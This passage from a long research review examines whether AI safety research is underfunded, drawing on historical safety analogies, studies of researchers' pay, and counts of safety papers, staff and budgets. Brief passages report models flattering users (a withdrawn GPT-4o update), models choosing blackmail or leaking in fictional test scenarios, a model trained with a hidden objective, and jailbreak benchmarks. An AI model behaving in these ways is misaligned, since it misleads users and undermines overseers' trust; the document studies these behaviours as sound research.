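| Wind-shear research | Airlines and instrument makers | Government, then instrument makers | Crashes in 1975, 1982 and 1985 | 3 years to field studies, 11 to the sensor programme |
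| Reactor-safety research | Reactor makers and operators | Government | Plans for a nuclear industry | None |
| INPO | All operators together | Operators | Three Mile Island | 2 years after a similar near miss |
| OpenSSL repairs | Most internet companies | Large technology companies | Heartbleed | Weeks after the flaw became public |
| CVE list | Security companies | Government | Need for common names | About 11 years after the first major worm |
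| Hartford's boiler inspections | The insurer | Policyholders | Boiler explosions | About 50 years |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Insurers, then manufacturers | Insurers, then manufacturers | Fear of electrical fires | About 12 years after the first public power stations |
| Insurers' crash ratings | Car insurers together | Car insurers | No single event | Decades |

In several cases, disasters explain when funding arrived. Money for safety work on boilers, nuclear operations and OpenSSL came soon after a single shocking event. But the explosion of 1824 led to nothing, and wind shear research was funded only after three crashes. Other work was funded without a disaster. Reactor research and NACA's work on ice had funders whose job was to look ahead, and Volvo expected to gain from safer cars. Road deaths far outnumbered deaths from boilers but received little research for decades, probably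 because they came one or two at a time. If AI follows this pattern, a harm spread thinly over millions of users could go unstudied for longer than a smaller but more dramatic one. Historians write more about dangers that ended in a disaster, so the table may make disasters look more important than they were.

Liability explains less of this safety research than one might expect. The 1838 boiler law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but victims brought few lawsuits, partly because many boat owners had too little money to pay damages. Until 1968, American courts mostly refused to hold carmakers responsible for injuries that a car's design had made worse, so liability can't have prompted Cornell's research or Volvo's belt. OpenSSL's licence disclaimed all liability, but companies still paid for repairs. In most of these cases the law was weak or the defendant had little money,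 so they are a poor test of what strong liability would do, and they don't contradict the statistical studies in which liability encouraged research by companies that could afford to pay. Liability also does not remove the spillover problem. A strong supporter of AI liability accepts, in a post from the Institute for Law & AI, that it can't by itself solve the public good problem in safety research.

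Shared harm is the best explanation for INPO, and it partly fits OpenSSL, where one flaw exposed thousands of companies at once. It fits cars badly, because a fatal crash in a Ford did not stop people from buying Chevrolets. Even in nuclear power, the prospect of shared harm was not enough to make operators police each other. In 1975 Congress made every operator contribute to the losses from a major accident at any plant, but Trout points out that the policing did not start until after Three Mile Island. Shared reputation can also lead companies to hide what they know. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

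Companies paid for safety research when they could keep enough of the benefit. Volvo gained a reputation for safety, instrument makers benefited from a rule that created customers, and Hartford inspected only the boilers it insured. Nuclear operators and car insurers shared the cost among everyone who would gain. AI developers could also share costs, and they have a shared reputation to protect. But they compete for the same customers and have to consider antitrust law. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, is an early version of an INPO for AI but still very far from being one.

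## Studies of researchers' pay, motives and opinions

Funding unprofitable research achieves little unless people will do the work. Aghion and colleagues assume in their model that scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own questions. A funder who wants a neglected field to grow quickly also needs some scientists to change subject. Economists have measured how willing scientists in biology and medicine are to take lower pay and to change subject. The evidence on AI researchers comes mainly from opinion surveys, interviews and advertised salaries.

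### Pay and the freedom to publish

Comparing the salaries of different scientists can hide how much pay they give up for the freedom to publish. Suppose a company that forbids publishing offers a very able biologist $120,000, and one that allows it offers her $90,000. A less able biologist gets offers of $90,000 and $67,500 from the same companies. If the abler biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the other takes the one that forbids it, both earn $90,000. Their salaries then show no pay cut for the freedom to publish, even though each was offered 25% less for the job that allowed it.

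Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several offers. In the working-paper version, firms that let their employees publish paid 25% less on average. Scientists still gave up pay for science when Stern left out academic jobs, so low university salaries don't explain the result. But the finding depends on comparing offers made to the same person.

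Scientists may accept lower pay because they enjoy taking part in open science, or because they expect their papers to get them a better job later, in which case the lower salary is partly an investment. A safety funder can count on the enjoyment of open science in any field that publishes, but the hope of a better job helps only if future employers value safety papers.

*The Price of Silence* examines these motives using a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, who considered industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. The extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and some wanted none. Scientists who saw publishing mainly as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who saw it mainly as a way to get jobs. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more, which is encouraging for employers who offer freedom to publish instead of higher pay. However,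 these results come from survey answers, whereas Stern used real job offers.

Because scientists differ so much, an average discount doesn't show what it would cost to expand a field. Suppose companies pay a salary of 100, and 100 people are qualified to do safety research elsewhere. Twenty of them would do it for 70, another 30 for 100, and the other 50 only for 130. A non-profit that needs 20 people can hire them for 1,400. A programme that needs 60 has to offer 130, and if it pays everyone the same, its wage bill is 7,800, more than five times as much for three times as many people. Hiring motivated people may therefore be a cheap way to fill a small gap, but not a large one.

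It is also uncertain which employers would benefit from such a discount in AI. Companies have the newest models and the most computing power, and they let their safety researchers publish some of their work, so a researcher who cares mainly about the science might accept less money to work at one. Universities and non-profits can more credibly offer independence from the developer, but neither study estimated how much pay researchers would give up for that.

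### The cost of changing subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He used targeted calls from the NIH, each of which sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children (Myers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, LSE, 2019). Scientists can apply to a call or seek an ordinary grant for a project of their own. Myers estimated how much extra money would compensate scientists for working on a less familiar topic, based on who applied and how close the topic was to their previous work.

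Competition complicates this estimate. Suppose a call offers three grants of $1 million and attracts 12 equally good applicants, so each can expect $250,000 on average. If the agency doubles the grants to $2 million and nobody else applies, each can expect $500,000. But if the larger grants attract six more applicants, each can expect only about $333,000. Myers's model allows for scientists considering what their rivals are likely to do.

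Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topic even slightly. According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference. This implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.33 million. At that price, a typical targeted call could pay for about two scientists for one year.

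A larger grant also pays for more research, so the extra money isn't all wasted. Myers found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, and the published paper concludes that this may more than offset the additional cost, which the funder has to pay first. The 2018 draft was less favourable, concluding that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar.

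By the draft's figure, getting 50 scientists to move to a slightly different subject for five years would cost an extra $250 million. AI researchers might move for less, because someone who trains language models can use many of the same skills and programs to study how those models fail, whereas a medical scientist who changes subject may need new equipment, samples and staff. But AI researchers also have better-paid alternatives than most medical scientists. Nobody has repeated Myers's study for AI, so the $250 million is only an illustration.

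A funder in a hurry should therefore start with people whose work is already close to the problem. Researchers who study why image classifiers make mistakes have less to learn than those who design faster computer chips. The funder could also define the topic more broadly to bring it closer to more people's work, but applicants may then relabel their existing work as safety research.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that the alignment researchers surveyed overestimated how much their community values high intelligence, and underestimated how much it values a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. If people outside the field share this misconception, some capable researchers may not apply, and correcting it may cost little.

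### What AI researchers say about priorities

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, it asks whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it does now, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". It defines safety research for respondents as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities.

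The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the details. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Among respondents, 72% wanted more or much more safety research.

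The table compares this result with earlier editions and with a separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| Survey | Year of responses | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% to 49%, depending on the report |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
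| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | About 70% |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The low response rates could matter a lot. If the 10% who responded in 2024 were typical, about 72% of all those invited want more safety research. If only 30% of those who didn't respond do, the true figure is about 34%. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected this kind of bias in the previous edition, because researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argues in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at these venues. Those researchers know the most about what the companies already do.

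The wording of the question matters too. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Paying customers want all of that, so its 68% doesn't show support for research that earns nothing. In 2016, AI Impacts also showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system could cause disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 70% called this at least a moderately important problem, but only about 8% thought working on it then was more valuable than working on other problems in the field.

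Respondents also answer the priority question relative to what society is doing at the time. The share who wanted more has stayed close to 70% since 2019. That could mean that the need has grown as fast as the research, or that most people approve of more safety research at almost any level. A respondent who wanted twice as much and one who wanted 50 times as much could give the same answer. The question also doesn't cover who should pay or what society should give up. These answers are therefore some evidence of undersupply, but they can't measure the shortfall.

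Researchers who want more safety research may disagree about which kind. In the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, 83% considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI makes false information easier to spread, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else. But a programme that funded only research on catastrophes would not be what many of the 72% who wanted more safety research had in mind.

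Researchers who want more safety research also don't necessarily do it themselves. Most of these respondents work on other things, and Myers's results suggest why they might not switch. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found a similar gap within the field. It surveyed AI safety and ethics researchers about research with human participants, such as studies of how people behave when they use an AI system. Technical, governance and sociotechnical researchers all valued such research more than they practised it. Personal motivation evidently isn't enough to determine what people study, even among those who have already chosen safety.

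### Company salaries and the pull of the mission

Advertised salaries give a rough idea of the pay that other employers compete with. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research posts on its safety teams at roughly $300,000 to $550,000 a year, plus shares in the company. The British government's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 (the top salary is about $190,000). Part of this gap comes from differences in seniority and from generally higher pay in America. The two employers may also be hiring different people, a problem that Stern avoided. A proper estimate would need offers from both to the same researchers.

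Even so, the gap looks too wide for a discount like Stern's to close. A researcher who could earn $400,000 at a company and would accept 25% less elsewhere still needs $300,000. If each researcher costs a foundation $500,000 a year, $10 million pays for 20 of them, or 26 if they all accept 25% less. If competition between companies then doubles the cost of each researcher, the same money pays for only 13, even with the discount.

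Pay for work on capabilities can be higher still. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers close to that size. Very few safety researchers could get such an offer, but a student choosing a subject may still notice which one leads to the largest salaries.

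Researchers can move to a company and still do safety research. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article about the interviews on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. It also reports that Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, and that Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

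Palisade acknowledges that these people are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. People who left safety research for a higher salary, or never entered the field because they couldn't afford to, would be less likely to volunteer for such a series. Any survey of current safety researchers has the same problem, since it leaves out everyone who found the pay too low to join or stay.

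The interviews suggest that some people choose an employer by where they think they can reduce risk most, which weakens the claim that salaries alone draw them to companies. If such people do join companies, the main loss may be in which problems get studied rather than in how much research gets done. A company can give its safety staff models and computing power that a university lacks, but it can also assign them to fix faults in the next product. Research that might delay the product, or that would help only outsiders, depends on people who turned down the company's offer and on funders who can pay them enough to keep refusing.

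## Counts of AI safety papers, staff and money

No official body keeps a register of AI safety research. The available estimates come from people who sorted papers, staff lists and budgets, often with a language model's help. They each defined safety differently, and their totals can differ severalfold, even for the same company.

### Safety's share of published papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study classified 1,178 of them, or about 12%, as research on safety and reliability.

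A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "privacy", "bias", "testing" and "trust" removed roughly half the papers because they contained none of these words. A language model then checked the rest and rejected about two-thirds of them. The definition covers a product's whole life, so it includes papers on racial bias in a hiring program and on whether models deceive their testers. It also includes performance benchmarks, so some of the 1,178 papers may measure what a model can do rather than what harm it might cause.

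Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers split the credit for each paper among those institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this count, about one in six company papers and one in eight university papers were about safety, but universities published more safety papers in total (438, against 255 from companies).

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found a much lower share. It counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI articles. Most of the gap probably arises because the two counts compare safety research with different totals. The Observatory's total covers AI research worldwide, including robotics, image recognition and many other uses. If 100 of 1,000 language-model papers are about safety, and other parts of AI produce 4,000 papers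 with none about safety, then safety is 10% of language-model research but 2% of AI research. The Observatory's figures also stop at about the time ChatGPT came out.

A third count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It put reliability and fairness in separate classes, so its definition of safety is narrower than that of Strauss and colleagues. The share of papers about safety still rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

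| Count | Period | What counts as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | 2017–2022 | Safety research across AI | All AI articles | About 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 – March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including bias, privacy and testing | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | 12% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | Advanced systems and misalignment | Papers accepted at three conferences | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |

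The same program applied the same rules to every year, so the large growth in the conference count is not just an effect of definitions. Some of it could still come from a change in vocabulary, if researchers now use the word "safety" for work they once described differently. The study also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

### What companies and universities study

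Most company safety papers are about alignment or about testing models, usually before release. Universities do far more of the work on ethics and bias. Company research is cited more, even though companies publish fewer papers. Strauss and colleagues credit companies with 1,527 generative AI papers and about 120,000 citations, and universities with 3,578 papers and about 79,000 citations.

A separate keyword search covered papers on particular risks and settings, whether or not they counted as safety research. Overall, the universities published 2.3 papers for each company paper. They published 53 on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical settings to the companies' 9. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, the counts were close, at 28 and 24. This roughly fits the idea that profit steers company research, since customers pay for accuracy while misinformation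 mostly harms people other than the customers. But customers don't obviously pay for research on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and papers on those split 16 to 6, close to the overall ratio.

The numbers are small and the keyword lists are narrow. A medical paper counted only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. By the study's classification, only about a quarter of the medical papers were safety research.

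Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern both to profit and to a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of danger and prioritizes unlikely catastrophes over the harm that products already do. A company might publish alignment research because its founders fear a catastrophe, because alignment makes a chatbot more useful, or both, and a count of papers can't distinguish these motives.

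Published papers are also an uncertain guide to what companies do internally. The same study found signs that several institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons. Companies are also hard to compare with one another. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified company research by title, but notes that DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to the blog posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's front pages.

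### Funders and employers named on the papers

The conference study also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for connections to specialized safety organizations, training programmes and funders, and found them in about 600. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appeared in 10. The share of safety papers connected to a specialized organization or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

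Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no visible link to the specialized funders. This weakens the claim that AI safety research depends on a handful of donors. University salaries and ordinary science grants probably paid for much of these researchers' work, but the search did not cover those sources. It also missed about 10% of links to the organizations it covered.

Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of these papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total, since some may be counted more than once. Companies publish much of their safety work elsewhere, so their share of all safety research is likely to be higher.

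Interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, accounts for 657 of the papers, and alignment training for 457. AI control, which aims to limit the damage an untrustworthy system could do, accounts for nine. The low count for control may partly reflect where people publish, because the subject is young and much of the work on it circulates as preprints.

### People

The most detailed headcount, Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many staff worked on safety.

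An academic commented on McAleese's post that the estimate counts only people at AI safety organizations. He thought the total was much too low because many university researchers work on safety without belonging to one, and McAleese largely agreed. Other errors make the total too high. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from advanced AI. The list of technical organizations also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at several thousand, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*.

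After AI companies declined to say how many safety staff they had, the columnist Parmy Olson asked the data firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai's March 2026 estimate, reported in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, was 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, which should make the figure higher.

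All the companies except xAI, which did not respond, said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams and that the count of 119 people "materially understates" the true number. This is plausible, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may have a general job title, but it is impossible to check. If Glass.ai found only one in three safety employees, the real share would be about 10%.

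McAleese's list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 people are about 15% of the technical staff he counts, which suggests that most of the field works outside the large AI companies. But using Glass.ai's count of 373 for the first three companies would raise the share to about 40%.

### Company budgets

The leading AI developers don't regularly publish what they spend on safety research, but they do announce individual contributions. In October 2023, for example, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety researchers. OpenAI also promised that year to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, but the promise doesn't show how much it spent.

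The largest recent contribution went to a new British laboratory. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government, £100 million from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic. The companies are giving computing power, credits for using their models, special access and technical help, not cash. Credits that sell for £100 may cost the company much less to provide, so the companies' figures aren't directly comparable with the government's. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Much of this work would be useful even if AI posed no biological danger, so a strict count of AI safety research would include only part of it.

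### Foundations and governments

*Field Building Analysis*, an EA Crux Project wiki page that collects other people's estimates, gives a rough figure of $110 million to $130 million for philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024. The acknowledgements in the conference papers suggest that the field has one dominant donor, much like research on neglected diseases.

The British government has one of the largest government budgets dedicated to AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models and researches their risks. In September 2026 Mint reported that the institute had an annual budget of about £66 million and received £240 million from the government in 2025. These figures probably overlap, because £240 million spread over four years is £60 million a year. Mint put the budget of the equivalent American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $10 million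 a year. Congress set aside up to that amount when it first funded the agency in 2024. At October 2026 exchange rates, the British institute's budget is almost nine times as large.

The government promised the institute another £120 million in its October 2026 Budget (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, 2026; Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Neither source gives a spending period. Spending the money in one year would nearly triple the institute's budget, while spreading it evenly over four years would raise the budget by £30 million a year, or about 45%.

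Other money in the same package is harder to classify. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £165 million for biosecurity, including the new laboratory. Another £40 million will pay for a unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue. Investigating accidents may produce useful knowledge, as it did in aviation, but responding to them is a public service rather than research.

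An agency's budget doesn't include everything a country spends on safety research, and adding government and philanthropic totals could count some programmes twice. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, ran a $20 million grant programme on safe AI systems with money from Open Philanthropy.

### Comparing safety spending with AI investment and GDP

Philanthropic spending on AI safety, at about $120 million, is tiny compared with corporate investment in AI. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that investment at about $252 billion worldwide in 2024, or about $2,100 for every philanthropic dollar spent on safety. EA Crux Project gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The gap between the two ratios shows how much they depend on what each total includes.

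Even an accurate ratio would not show that there is too little safety research. The philanthropic figure leaves out what companies spend on their own safety staff, who may be the most expensive part of the field. The investment figure includes company takeovers, which create no new technology. If companies doubled their total investment next year by building more data centres, the ratio would double without any cut in safety research. More AI may well call for more safety research, but nobody has shown that the two should grow in proportion.

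In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They based this figure on a judgement about priorities and did not calculate the best amount.

Jones's benchmark for spending is at least 1% of GDP in most of his scenarios, or about $300 billion a year for the United States. Philanthropic spending and the British and American agencies' budgets total roughly $220 million, less than a thousandth of that. The gap is so wide that errors in the budget figures hardly matter. But the benchmark isn't limited to research, and it depends on how effective the spending is, which budget totals don't measure.

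Evidence on what funders could do with more money would be more useful. Some AI safety grantmakers say they pass over promising projects because they have too few staff to assess them. If that is the main obstacle, worthwhile research is not being done, but a larger donation would not immediately fix it. A list of proposals that funders rejected, with independent ratings of their quality, would be better evidence of undersupply than any of these ratios.

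### What the International AI Safety Reports say

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest official review of the subject. Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise the writers. The first edition, in January 2025, warned that competitive pressure might lead companies to invest less in managing risk. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discusses harms that fall on outsiders.

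Both editions say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose measures that don't work, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. Limited evidence is also a problem for claims about undersupply. The reports explain why a market might produce too little safety, but they don't estimate how much research companies would do if they bore all the harm their systems cause. Their endorsement of the market-failure argument therefore provides more expert agreement with the theory than new data. The 2026 edition also says that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its contributors or the governments that supported it.

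### The dispute over what to count

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition, thousands of people do safety research, including academics who work on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile). The number could be a few hundred if only work aimed at preventing catastrophes from future systems counts.

The argument for counting broadly is that useful methods often come from people working on something else. A robot that cleans by minimizing dust may throw away dusty valuables or tear open a cushion to reach the dust inside. A company that wants to sell the robot has to teach it what its owner wants, which is an alignment problem, and researchers who never think about catastrophe may solve part of that problem.

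Those who prefer a narrow count reply that the hardest problems need people deliberately trying to solve them. An image classifier that copes with bad weather is safer, but building one may teach researchers little about how to tell whether a highly capable system is hiding its intentions. They also worry that academics will choose the parts of a problem that are easiest to publish.

Most of this disagreement is about how heavily to discount indirect work. Suppose 600 people work directly on catastrophic risk and another 5,000 work on general AI reliability. If an hour of the general work does a tenth as much to prevent catastrophe as an hour of direct work, the 5,000 count as 500 specialists and nearly double the size of the field. At a hundredth, they count as 50 and add only about 8%. Nobody has measured the discount, and it can't be worked out from better headcounts.

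A single total can also hide a shortage in one area. Progress in one line of research makes up for neglect of another if the two are alternative ways to solve the same problem, but not if a safe system needs both. A thousand papers on training models to follow instructions would not substitute for a method of telling whether a model only appears to follow them.

The two sides also see shortages in different places. Strauss and colleagues think companies focus too much on hypothetical catastrophes and too little on products already in use. They want outside researchers to have access to records of how people use those products and what goes wrong. Researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe tend to think that commercial pressure will fix many product faults and that their own subject is the neglected one. Both could be right, since misinformation and a future loss of control over AI would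 each mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a funder would spend the next million dollars very differently depending on which view they accepted.

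## What AI companies and public programmes have done on safety

The most widely used safety method in commercial AI began as alignment research and also made language models much easier to sell, so it is a good test of the claim that alignment pays for itself.

### Training on human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour of a person's time to give. The researchers wanted a way to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, which is a basic problem in alignment.

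OpenAI later applied the idea to language models. A model that has only learned to predict the next words of a text may respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the remedy. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly.

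People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the trained models invented facts roughly half as often as GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made these models the default for its business customers in early 2022 and trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year.

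This shows that alignment research can have a large private return, but the return came about five years after the first experiments. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to sell. The history fits the theories of Nelson and of Aghion and colleagues, in which funders with motives other than profit pay for the early stage and companies take over once a product seems close.

Feedback training also solved only the part of the problem that customers cared about. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who produced the training data to put helpfulness to the user first. When a user asked for offensive text, the trained model wrote more offensive text than GPT-3 did, and it showed no clear improvement on tests for bias. The model had what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, meaning that it did what its operator wanted regardless of the effect on others. Companies have since trained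 their models to refuse many dangerous requests, which protects their reputations. But refusals annoy customers, so companies have a reason to train their models to refuse less than would be safest for other people.

Pleasing users can even make a model less safe for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI thought that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Market pressure corrected the fault within days because users could easily see it and many complained.

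Critics of feedback training argue that it did harm overall because it made language models profitable, which intensified the race to build better ones. Christiano replied in 2023 that it had probably sped up AI only slightly, because companies could have got much of the same benefit with cruder methods. If he is right, feedback training did less harm than its critics think, but alignment research deserves less credit for the models' commercial success.

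### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

If more capable models were automatically safer, companies would produce safety as a by-product and there would be little need for anyone else to fund it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, using the safety benchmarks of the time. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, ranked about two dozen chat models by it, and compared that ranking with the one from each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

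| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | HarmBench | −31.4% |
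| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could improve these scores simply by training a larger model, then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also set out the argument that alignment research had turned into "business alignment", which trained models to be good at paid tasks such as writing code and summarizing documents. They add that researchers applying for grants can also present capability work as safety work.

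The benchmarks at the bottom of the table are more useful to a funder looking for neglected problems. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so ordinary product development would not fix these faults. However, some high scores elsewhere in the table may come from safety work rather than capability, because the developers of the most capable models also tend to have the largest safety teams. The benchmarks may also omit the most important risks. Even a perfect correlation in 2024 between models' capability and how well they matched people's preferences would not show that much more capable systems will do what their developers intend.

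Later studies with newer models support the general warning, with some qualifications. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models differently, so a company could choose the test that made its model look best. One question in BBQ, a bias test, describes two people who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may get this wrong, but so may one that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because a word like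 "bias" covers several different things.

For AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, whether safety appears to rise with capability can depend on the score used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a test in which a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether they were safe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, above five of the 21 models. Models' scores on that measure correlated strongly with their general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they judged correctly hardly correlated with it. In a separate test with 21 models, those with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found only a weak relationship between a model's general capability and its tendency to behave dangerously. These samples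 are small, but they give no reason to expect that more capable agents will automatically be more restrained.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research is less obviously profitable than feedback training, but AI companies have paid for some of the best-known work. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of internal patterns in one of its models that corresponded to concepts. When its researchers strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result shows the value of access more clearly than that of interpretability.

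In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that a popular technique for finding such patterns did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on the technique. A company that cared only about profit would have little reason to tell its rivals about this failure.

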